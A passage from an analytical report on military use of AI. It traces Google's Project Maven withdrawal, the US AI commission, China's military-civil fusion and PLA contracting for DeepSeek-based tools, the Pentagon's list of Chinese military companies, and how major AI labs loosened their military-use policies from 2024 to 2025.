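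Nearly 4,000 employees had signed by mid-May, and about a dozen resigned. Gizmodo (2018) reported that a separate group, the Tech Workers Coalition, was also asking Amazon and IBM to refuse work for the Pentagon. More than 90 academics signed a letter of support in May, and more than 700 had signed by the start of June.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 but would not renew it. She did not rule out other military AI work, The Intercept (2018) noted. She had apologised in April for signing the contract before Google had ethical rules for such work, and promised to write some, according to Fortune (2018).

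Pichai published Google's AI Principles a week after the June announcement. They ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them, and surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. But they allowed Google to keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The staff had asked for a ban on all warfare technology, and Pichai gave them a narrower ban that Google would interpret for itself. It was unclear, for example, whether software that picked out vehicles in drone footage directly helped to injure people. The principles had some effect at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. But it also lacked some of the security certifications it needed,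 and might have lost anyway. Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

### What gave the staff leverage

Fewer than one in twenty of Alphabet's more than 85,000 employees signed the letter, so their numbers alone do not explain why Google gave way. The contract was easy to give up, since $9 million was less than 0.01 per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue of about $111 billion. Even the $250 million a year mentioned in the internal emails would have been about 0.2 per cent.

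AI engineers, by contrast, were scarce and could easily find other jobs. Work had worried that the Pentagon would have to compete with companies for them, and Google had to compete with its rivals. A reputation for military work could have harmed Google's recruitment by more than Maven was worth. The engineers' leverage came mainly from the threat to leave, because technology staff had little formal organisation. They could also organise more easily in 2018 than they could later. A source told Fortune (2026) that Google learned from the protest and closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists.

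The Pentagon had attracted Google with money, but it accepted the company's refusal without trying to force it to stay. It also had other options. According to Air University, more than 100 companies had attended a Maven event for industry.

In 2019 Google told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over its work on Maven and use Google's ordinary cloud computing for part of it (The Intercept, 2019). Google had stopped supplying AI for the project, but its computers could still help run it. Palantir, a data-analysis company with early backing from In-Q-Tel, later became Maven's best-known contractor.

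Maven kept growing. A Department of Defense budget sheet for fiscal 2020 lists $221.2 million for the project, less than Google alone had hoped to earn from it in a year, and describes plans to extend it from drone video to other kinds of intelligence. Google's withdrawal after the protest had little visible effect on what the Pentagon could buy, but Gentile and colleagues consider it a blow to the Third Offset, whose planners had assumed that the leading civilian companies would cooperate.

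### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018, two months after Google's decision, Congress created a commission to advise it on AI and national security. *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (Edwards, 2018) reports an initial budget of $10 million. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), the administration and congressional committee leaders were to choose up to 15 members. The commission's remit included the ethics of military AI as well as its uses.

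Schmidt chaired the commission, and Work, who had left the Pentagon in 2017, was vice-chairman. The other members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business. Work, the author of the Third Offset, had wanted to recruit some of their companies.

The commission began work in 2019 and delivered its final report in March 2021. It argued that China had the talent, resources and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and pointed to the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030. It saw the danger as economic as well as military, so it called for more research, more skilled immigrants and a domestic supply of advanced chips. It also wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI widely by 2025.

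NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) asked Congress to double funding for civilian AI research to $2 billion in 2021. The commission's final report proposed doubling civilian funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and called for the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025.

If Congress had agreed, the Pentagon's share of federal AI research would have been roughly 20 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in the 1980s. The commission cited a military rival to argue for a mostly civilian increase, which is close to the policy that Ding's theory of diffusion would support. But Congress did not increase civilian research funding as the commission proposed.

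Many smaller proposals did become law, though it is hard to say how many. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), which summarises an article in Wired, reports that the commission's recommendations appeared in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. That cannot be the number of separate acts, because Congress passed fewer than 100 that year, but it may be the number of individual provisions.

To get its recommendations adopted, the commission supplied draft legislation, and its staff spent the months after the final report trying to place proposals in the next defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* describes a section of that act that requires the Pentagon to report on what it is doing about the recommendations and how much it is spending,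 which is much weaker than requiring it to carry them out.

Critics objected that several commissioners could profit from their own advice. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sold cloud computing or wanted to sell more of it to the government, and Schmidt invested in AI companies while he was chairman. Even civilian spending could bring these firms business, such as the national pool of computing power that the commission wanted for university researchers, for which cloud companies were obvious suppliers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access to the commission's records and meetings, and a federal judge ruled in 2019 and 2020 that open-records and open-meetings laws applied to the commission.

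The main reply is that the people who understood the technology best worked for these companies, as Hagel had in effect admitted in 2014. Congress also knew who employed the members and could reject their advice, as it did with the largest spending proposal. Their expertise is a good reason to ask executives for evidence, but a weaker reason to let them vote on the recommendations.

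## China: how the army gains access to civilian AI, 2015 to 2026

China's leaders faced much the same problem as Robert Work. By 2015 the country's best AI came from companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, which made their money from advertising and online shopping. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile force, bought most of its equipment from a few state-owned defence groups. That year President Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy. Published contracts show that the PLA buys a good deal of civilian AI. They are weak evidence that it can direct the companies that develop it, although American officials have often described military-civil fusion as a system that hands the PLA whatever Chinese companies invent.

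### How military-civil fusion works

The policy's roots go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods, as McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) recount in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. That was a form of spin-off. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi has put more weight on spin-on, in which the PLA draws on civilian technology. He also wants civilian firms to compete for PLA orders so that the protected state groups have to improve.

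In January 2017 the Communist Party's Politburo created a central commission for military-civil fusion and made Xi its chairman. Much of its work was to remove obstacles created by other officials. A civilian company that wanted to supply the PLA could need a secrecy clearance, a production licence and a place on the army's register of suppliers. These came from different bodies that could not overrule one another, but a commission under Xi could overrule any of them.

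Six months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Military-civil fusion was one of the plan's six main tasks. The State Council wanted regular contact between universities, companies and military units, and AI that could help with command decisions, war games and weapons. But most of the plan concerned factories, hospitals, cities and schools. Ding's theory of diffusion would support that civilian emphasis.

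Part of the money comes through guidance funds. A ministry or local government starts a fund with public money to attract private investors to a chosen industry, and the fund buys shares in companies. State investment can lead to military sales, as it did with the drone maker Sichuan Tengden. A former engineer from a state aircraft group founded the company in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily. It later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it near Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. But local governments also invest to create jobs and tax revenue, so their shareholdings are a poor measure of military influence.

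Joint laboratories bring civilian engineers and defence researchers together on military problems. In January 2018 Baidu set one up with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state defence group, to work on command and control. The Nanjing institute later won five of the PLA contracts that McFaul and colleagues examined, including one worth $5.1 million for a system to combine large amounts of data. It is not publicly known whether Baidu took part in that work.

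### What the law permits

Three laws come up most often in arguments about whether a Chinese company can refuse the state.

| Law | What it permits | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | Authorities can requisition civilian goods and facilities | Applies once the state has ordered mobilisation, and owners can claim compensation |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Intelligence agencies, including the army's, can ask any organisation or citizen for help | Covers intelligence work, and has no provision on developing or buying weapons |
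| Cybersecurity Law (2017) | Police and state security agencies can require technical help from companies that run networks | Covers national security and criminal investigations, and does not name the army |

None of these laws clearly requires a lab to train a model for the PLA in peacetime. The limits may give companies little protection, however, because they cannot rely on Chinese courts to uphold them against the Communist Party. Officials can also persuade companies by less formal means, such as licences, subsidies and the threat of an investigation.

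The laws therefore give the state authority, in Lasswell's sense, but they don't show whether it has used that authority on a frontier lab. Researchers have published thousands of PLA tenders and contracts, and none of them records an order to hand over a model. This is only weak evidence that the state has not issued one, because the intelligence law also obliges people to keep such requests secret. Commercial contracts are easier to study because the PLA publishes many of them.

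### What the contracts show

When a PLA unit wants to buy something, it may publish a request for proposals. After choosing a supplier, it may publish an award notice with the winner's name and often the price. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used both kinds of document.

In CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy (2021) examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that PLA units and state defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. They identified 273 suppliers, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. Only 8 per cent of the suppliers were on American export-control or sanctions lists. Some suppliers were in the business of buying foreign components and reselling them to PLA units or sanctioned defence companies.

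McFaul and colleagues then collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA had published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. The 2,090 notices that listed prices totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so these contracts are a tiny part of its military spending.

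1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more. In the table below, the shares and the number of contracts for state-owned companies are calculated from their figures.

| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Share of contracts | Known value | Share of known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
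| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |

Companies outside the state sector won nearly half the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. Contracts won by state-owned companies were worth $747,340 on average, more than four times as much as the others'. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research bodies with long-standing defence ties. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state group.

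The leading company outside the state sector was iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a well-known speech recognition company, until 2021, and iFlytek executives remained among its ultimate owners. As its case shows, Chinese companies are hard to classify. McFaul and colleagues counted a company as state-owned only if it reported being so, and they expect that many of the others have indirect or hidden links to the state.

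Universities outside the defence system also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua University. The Shanghai work included tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies, according to Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. East China Normal University won five contracts, although an Australian research institute that tracks military links had rated it a low risk. Foreign universities that want to avoid helping the PLA may therefore find it hard to choose safe partners.

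Companies without state ownership won 61 per cent of their recorded bids, about the same as universities and state-owned companies. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign of real competition. The comparison is fairly weak, because each notice lists only the three strongest bidders and the sample includes only organisations that had won at least twice, which excludes any company the PLA always rejected.

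The notices also exclude classified purchases, and the PLA usually buys major weapons from state groups without public competition. Private companies' share of all military AI may therefore be smaller than their share of these contracts. But a company that does well in a public contract can later receive unpublished orders by invitation.

The PLA published about a fifth more AI award notices between May and December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. Comparing the 2021 and 2025 studies cannot show growth in PLA buying over a longer period, because they covered different buyers and products, and one used eight months of records while the other used two years.

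It is also unclear whether military-civil fusion brought in the new suppliers. Seventy-three of the companies without state ownership were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting the policy. But Chinese investors were also investing heavily in AI in those years, and many of the companies would probably have existed anyway. They had commercial reasons to seek military work, which can bring subsidies, prestige and better margins than crowded civilian markets. McFaul and colleagues do not settle whether the policy was the cause.

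### DeepSeek and Qwen

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a frontier lab in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on their own computers. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models the same way.

By March 2025, a PLA unit in Anhui province was already seeking a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack", according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States had barred from export to China, to research radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Qwen models. In August, another unit requested a DeepSeek system that could translate documents,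 analyse flight paths and compare images.

Sources differ on how common these requests are. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents that asked for DeepSeek over six months, although the PLA's purchasing site posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts to build the tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells computers with Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work.

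Patents and papers describe more ambitious uses. Beihang University, which specialises in military aviation, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms choose how to attack small, slow aircraft. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that claim or establish whether all the products it read about existed. Tenders record what units want and patents describe methods, so neither proves that a system exists.

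Some Chinese military researchers have doubts about DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at an artillery and air defence academy who found R1 too large for small drones. They preferred V3, another DeepSeek model, but warned that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other analysts worried that an enemy could study or tamper with openly published code. But the head of science and technology at a state aircraft design institute said that his team was already using DeepSeek.

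DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions about military use, Alibaba did not reply to questions about Qwen, and Huawei declined to comment on its chips. A State Department spokesperson said DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The public tenders do not settle that claim, because they show units asking contractors for tools based on DeepSeek's models, which a contractor can build without DeepSeek's help.

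DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for V3 prohibited military applications. The company released R1 a month later under a standard open-source licence that allows any use, and moved V3 to the same licence in March 2025. American labs also dropped restrictions on military work at about that time. DeepSeek's change does not necessarily reflect pressure from the PLA, because a simpler licence is also more attractive to commercial customers.

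The PLA can use an AI model without having influence over its developer, so access and influence need separate evidence. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that the PLA's intelligence work had drawn on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Meta did not have to cooperate, because the PLA could download its models like anyone else.

McFaul and Bresnick report one clearer case of the Chinese state shaping the labs' choices. Beijing has issued guidance to limit the labs' use of foreign chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run their models on more Chinese ones. This gives the state influence over the labs' computing power, but the guidance comes from the civilian government and serves industrial policy at least as much as it serves the PLA.

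### The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies"

Section 1260H of the US defence act for fiscal 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company qualifies if the PLA owns or controls it. It can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry, for example because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or has knowingly accepted certain kinds of state help.

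On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of companies with alleged Chinese military ties from roughly 130 names to 188. CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies* reports that the additions included Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so the list now included China's three largest publicly traded internet companies. The Pentagon could no longer contract with companies on the list from the end of June 2026, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*.

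The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba because the company was affiliated with the industry ministry. That ministry oversees the defence universities that supply many of the PLA's researchers, but it also makes industrial policy for most of Chinese technology, so the affiliation is weak evidence of what Alibaba sells or who buys it. For Unitree, the Pentagon cited government help that came with an official designation for small and medium-sized firms. Reuters noted that state media had shown armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. This seems better evidence of military use, but it does not establish that Unitree sold or armed the robots.

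Alibaba replied that it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy." It sued in California on 23 June, claiming that the Pentagon had denied it due process and given no substantial evidence (Dang, 2026, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*). Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the report. Baidu called the idea that it was a military company "entirely baseless", and BYD also denied being one.

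A separate law barred the Pentagon from dealing with companies whose lobbyists also worked for anyone on the list, so many Washington firms had dropped their Chinese clients. On 26 October a federal judge stopped the government from enforcing this rule over Alibaba's lobbyists, but she left the company on the list until the court could examine the Pentagon's evidence, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026).

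A case brought by the drone maker DJI has examined in more detail what counts as a military company. In August 2026 an appeals court in Washington rejected three of DJI's four main arguments, including its claim that there was too little evidence that the Chinese government had helped it (RadarOnline, *Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Forced Back Into Court Over Secret Evidence*, 2026). But the Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The court found "no publicly stated rationale" on that point and told the lower court to reconsider it, this time with the option of reading the secret record.

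DJI says it opposes any military use of its products, while McFaul and Bresnick have seen documents in which the PLA asks for DJI drones. Both can be true, because the PLA can buy DJI drones from a dealer. If making goods the army finds useful counts as contributing to the defence industry, almost any successful technology firm belongs on the Pentagon's list. If a company has to cooperate knowingly, the Pentagon needs evidence of the company's own conduct, and much of that evidence may be secret.

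Diplomacy may also have affected the list. In February 2026, while President Trump was preparing to visit Beijing, the Pentagon posted a version without the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it the same day with little explanation. Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's* reports that both companies were back on the list in June, less than a month after the visit. Companies sometimes come off the list for reasons such as a change of name, so the February version does not prove that the Pentagon had cleared either of them.

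### How much access the state really has

Some analysts and officials believe the Chinese state can obtain almost anything a private AI company makes. They can point out that the laws are broadly worded, that the PLA adopted DeepSeek quickly, that hundreds of private companies competed for PLA work, and that no Chinese company is well known for withdrawing from a military project as Google did from Project Maven. McFaul and Bresnick argue from such evidence that slowing China's civilian labs would slow the PLA, since those labs, not the government, develop the country's best models.

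Other researchers think the army struggles to use civilian technology. In CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. McFaul and colleagues still describe high barriers to private suppliers, and say that state groups are largely safe from competition in major weapons. State-owned companies received most of the known contract money even in a field where civilian firms lead, which supports their account.

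Private companies also have a lot to lose from being linked to the army. In January 2024 Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by more than 10 per cent in a day after the South China Morning Post linked its chatbot, Ernie, to research at a PLA university. Baidu said that it had no partnership with the university and that any researchers who used Ernie would have used the public version. Alibaba's lawsuit suggests that it is similarly cautious about its foreign business. But the denials are weak evidence, because a company with secret military contracts would have just as much reason to deny them.

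The absence of public refusals is hard to interpret. Employees of a Chinese lab would take a much greater personal risk than Google's engineers by signing an open letter and talking to reporters, and a company that had turned the PLA down would be unlikely to publicise it. The central government has also used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public in recent years. Officials may have lost interest in the policy, or they may be avoiding the attention the name attracts abroad. McFaul and colleagues think the policy's aims have not changed.

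Strong evidence shows that the PLA has access to civilian AI. It can download the leading Chinese models and hire contractors to adapt them. The evidence that it influences what DeepSeek or Alibaba develops is much weaker, and there is no public example of it overruling either company. Open models may make such control less necessary, as long as the labs keep publishing their best work.

### Each programme as a reason for the other

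Chinese and American officials each justify military AI by pointing to the other country. In its defence white paper of July 2019, the Chinese government accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology. It said intelligent warfare was on the horizon and warned that the PLA risked falling a technological generation behind. On 28 August 2023, US Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people.

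Both statements fit the security dilemma. But officials also cite rivals to win support, as Robert Kahn did in his drafts for Strategic Computing. China's 2017 plan also had large economic aims that would have made sense without an American military programme.

China and the United States also copy each other's methods. Under Hu, Chinese officials studied how the United States and others combined civilian and military technology before developing their own version. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul reviewed thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. They found the PLA building prototypes and buying on short timetables, and they urged Washington to respond by reforming its own defence purchasing.

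## AI labs rewrite their rules on military work, 2022 to early 2025

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had shown that a large AI company could refuse the Pentagon with few consequences. Yet between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military work or signed agreements to supply the military. There is no public sign that the Pentagon forced any of them to do so. Their circumstances had changed in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States restricted chip exports to China and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

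Ukrainian forces relied heavily on commercial technology, including SpaceX's satellite terminals, Chinese hobby drones and Palantir software that helped them find targets. The war gave engineers a more sympathetic picture of military work than Maven had, because a democracy was defending itself against a larger neighbour. It is unclear how much this influenced the labs. None of them mentioned Ukraine in the announcements that followed, although OpenAI's first big defence project was protection against drones, a threat the war had made familiar.

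ChatGPT gave the labs a general-purpose product to sell. Maven's software did one narrow job, and Google's engineers had to help adapt it to military footage. A chatbot can summarise a report or write code for an accountant or an intelligence officer without modification, so a ban on all military use also stops army payroll clerks from using it. Defence officials saw the appeal but had doubts. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks said that most of the AI then on offer was not mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). The Intercept also found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested American military staff were already using it for paperwork.

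### Chip controls and the labs' interests

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave mainly military reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The bureau argued that China used such technology to produce advanced weapons and to speed up military planning and decisions. It also cited human rights abuses.

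The rule on chips set one threshold for how fast a chip calculates and another for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Data exchange matters because labs train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, reached both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia could sell the A800 in China until Commerce tightened the rule a year later.

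Most of the limits applied to any buyer in China, civilian or military. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) connects them to remarks by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. A ban on military buyers alone would achieve little if military-civil fusion gives the PLA whatever Chinese companies have, but limits on the whole country also hold back its commercial labs.

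American labs therefore gained a commercial interest in a security policy. The controls cost Nvidia sales, but they made it harder for Chinese competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic to train models. Labs could also describe their lead as a national asset when they asked for electricity, data centres or lighter regulation. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that strong chip controls would help keep democracies ahead. He denied that they were a way to avoid competing with Chinese companies. He may well have been sincere, but Anthropic stood to benefit from the controls.

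The same reasoning also exposed the labs to controls. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

Commerce, a civilian department, wrote and administered all these rules. The Pentagon sits with Commerce, State and Energy on the committee that decides which foreign companies go on the Entity List, the main export blacklist. Adding a company takes a majority vote and removing one takes a unanimous vote, so the Pentagon alone can block a removal but cannot add a company. Rivalry with China had greatly increased the government's power over the AI industry, but civilian agencies held most of the new power.

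### Old rules and new ones

| Date | Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Banned using its service to "develop or use weapons" or harm people, with no general military ban |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Banned weapons and battlefield management, with no exception for governments | Kept the bans, but could "tailor use restrictions" in contracts with some governments |
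| November 2024 | Meta | Banned the use of its Llama models for military purposes, warfare and espionage | Kept the ban, but exempted US agencies, their contractors and similar bodies in four allied countries |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Offered two Claude models to US intelligence agencies through Amazon | Also supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's software |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Banned the development and use of weapons | Kept the rule, but agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones |
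| February 2025 | Google | Listed weapons and some surveillance among "applications we will not pursue" | Removed the list, and promised to weigh benefits against risks and respect international law |

OpenAI made its change without an announcement, as part of a longer rewrite of its usage policy. It told The Intercept that it wanted clearer rules that were easy to remember. It also wanted to pursue some national security work, and was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA. According to Army Technology, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects. The concern was reasonable, but a written exception for cybersecurity would have resolved it. OpenAI instead deleted the general ban, and its spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the remaining rule against harm covered all military use.

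Critics pointed out that armies do much besides developing weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, told The Intercept that the new wording left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. She thought this distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about the risks of military use with OpenAI researchers, objected that OpenAI now emphasised the law over safety. Legal military work could still get civilians killed if a model invents facts. Felix answered that OpenAI prohibited any use of its technology, "including by the military", to develop weapons or injure people.

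The bans on weapons and "battlefield management applications" in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) applied to every customer. The company's *Usage Policy* (2024) kept these bans but allowed different terms for certain governments if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the safeguards were adequate. *Expanding access to Claude for government* explains that a few agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for example to expose sabotage campaigns or give early warning of military action, which might leave time for diplomacy. Weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking remained prohibited.

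By 2026, Anthropic had added domestic surveillance to the bans listed in its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*. The document also set out what the company considered before making an exception, including an agency's legal powers, how independent its oversight was, and whether it would keep talking to Anthropic. Under these terms Anthropic made the final decision, a right the Pentagon challenged in 2026.

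In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on a Palantir system that Amazon supported and the government had cleared for secret data. They promised faster analysis and better-informed decisions, with officials keeping the final say. Palantir's main evidence came from insurance, where it said 78 AI agents had cut a two-week task to three hours. Anthropic normally monitors customers for breaches of its policy, but its uncleared staff could probably see little of what happened on a classified network, which weakened its oversight even where its rules had not changed.

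Meta's licence had barred military use of Llama, as Mobile World Live reported, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban, which mostly restrained those who respected it, such as American defence contractors. Days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that researchers for the PLA had developed military tools with an older Llama model. Clegg (2024) named 14 partner companies in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, while Scale AI was adapting it for work much closer to fighting, such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

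OpenAI's agreement with Anduril tested its remaining ban on weapons. According to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats to help soldiers detect and respond to drones faster. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant move into defence so far.

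Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the technology would protect American troops. A system that helps shoot down a drone need not injure anyone, so the project arguably complies with the ban. But Anduril's announcement mentions the threat from crewed aircraft, and software that tracks drones could presumably be adapted to track them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* (2024) reported unease among OpenAI's staff. This unease did not grow into a protest on the scale of the one over Maven, and the project went ahead.

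Google replaced its *AI Principles* on 4 February 2025. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) used an archived copy to show that the 2018 list of uses Google ruled out was still online on 30 January. Google declined to answer their specific questions about weapons.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general technology with billions of users, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks for using it safely. They also wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to develop AI that "supports national security". Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014.

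Human rights groups criticised the new version. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch called the loss of Google's red lines "a concerning shift" and argued that voluntary principles could not replace regulation, according to BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) contrasts a clear promise not to build certain things with a vaguer one to carry out checks. Google replied that it would still test its systems, keep people overseeing them and assess each project. Assessing projects individually would let Google approve useful defensive work that a fixed list might forbid, but would make it harder for outsiders to tell when it had broken its commitments.

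Employees also had less power to resist than in 2018. Google fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, without success.

### Rivalry and commercial motives

The companies named China in only two of the six announcements, Meta's and the one for OpenAI and Anduril. Google cited "global competition" and said democracies should lead in AI, but did not name a rival. OpenAI did not cite geopolitical rivalry in January 2024, and Anthropic did not cite it in either of its announcements. Such arguments appeared in neither of the two announcements before November 2024, but in three of the four that followed.

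Such a count is a rough guide to motives. Anthropic did not mention China when it announced the Palantir agreement, yet Amodei wrote about competition with China at length less than three months later. A company can also cite China to please officials. By the time of the Anduril agreement, Washington saw AI as a global race, "chiefly with China", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

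The timing of two changes fits a response to Chinese progress. Meta made its exception days after the Reuters report on the PLA, and Google dropped its pledge two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. However, Meta must have started before the report, because it could hardly have arranged 14 partnerships in a few days. Domestic politics could also explain Google's timing. Fortune (2025) noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Meta was not reacting to Trump's victory, because it announced its exception the day before the 2024 election.

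All four companies had commercial reasons as well:

- For OpenAI, the new rule opened up a "lucrative" market, as Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, pointed out. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, was already a major defence contractor. In December 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI might join Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX in bidding for Pentagon contracts.
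- Anthropic was negotiating a funding round that could value it at $40 billion when it announced the Palantir agreement, according to The Decoder. A TechCrunch article, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, said AI companies were seeking defence customers for "strategic and fiscal reasons".
- Meta gave Llama away, so it had less to gain from direct sales. Clegg wanted American open models to become a world standard, as Linux and Android had. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, connected the exception to the dispute over whether companies should publish their models at all. Military users gave Meta an answer to the charge that open models mainly helped China.
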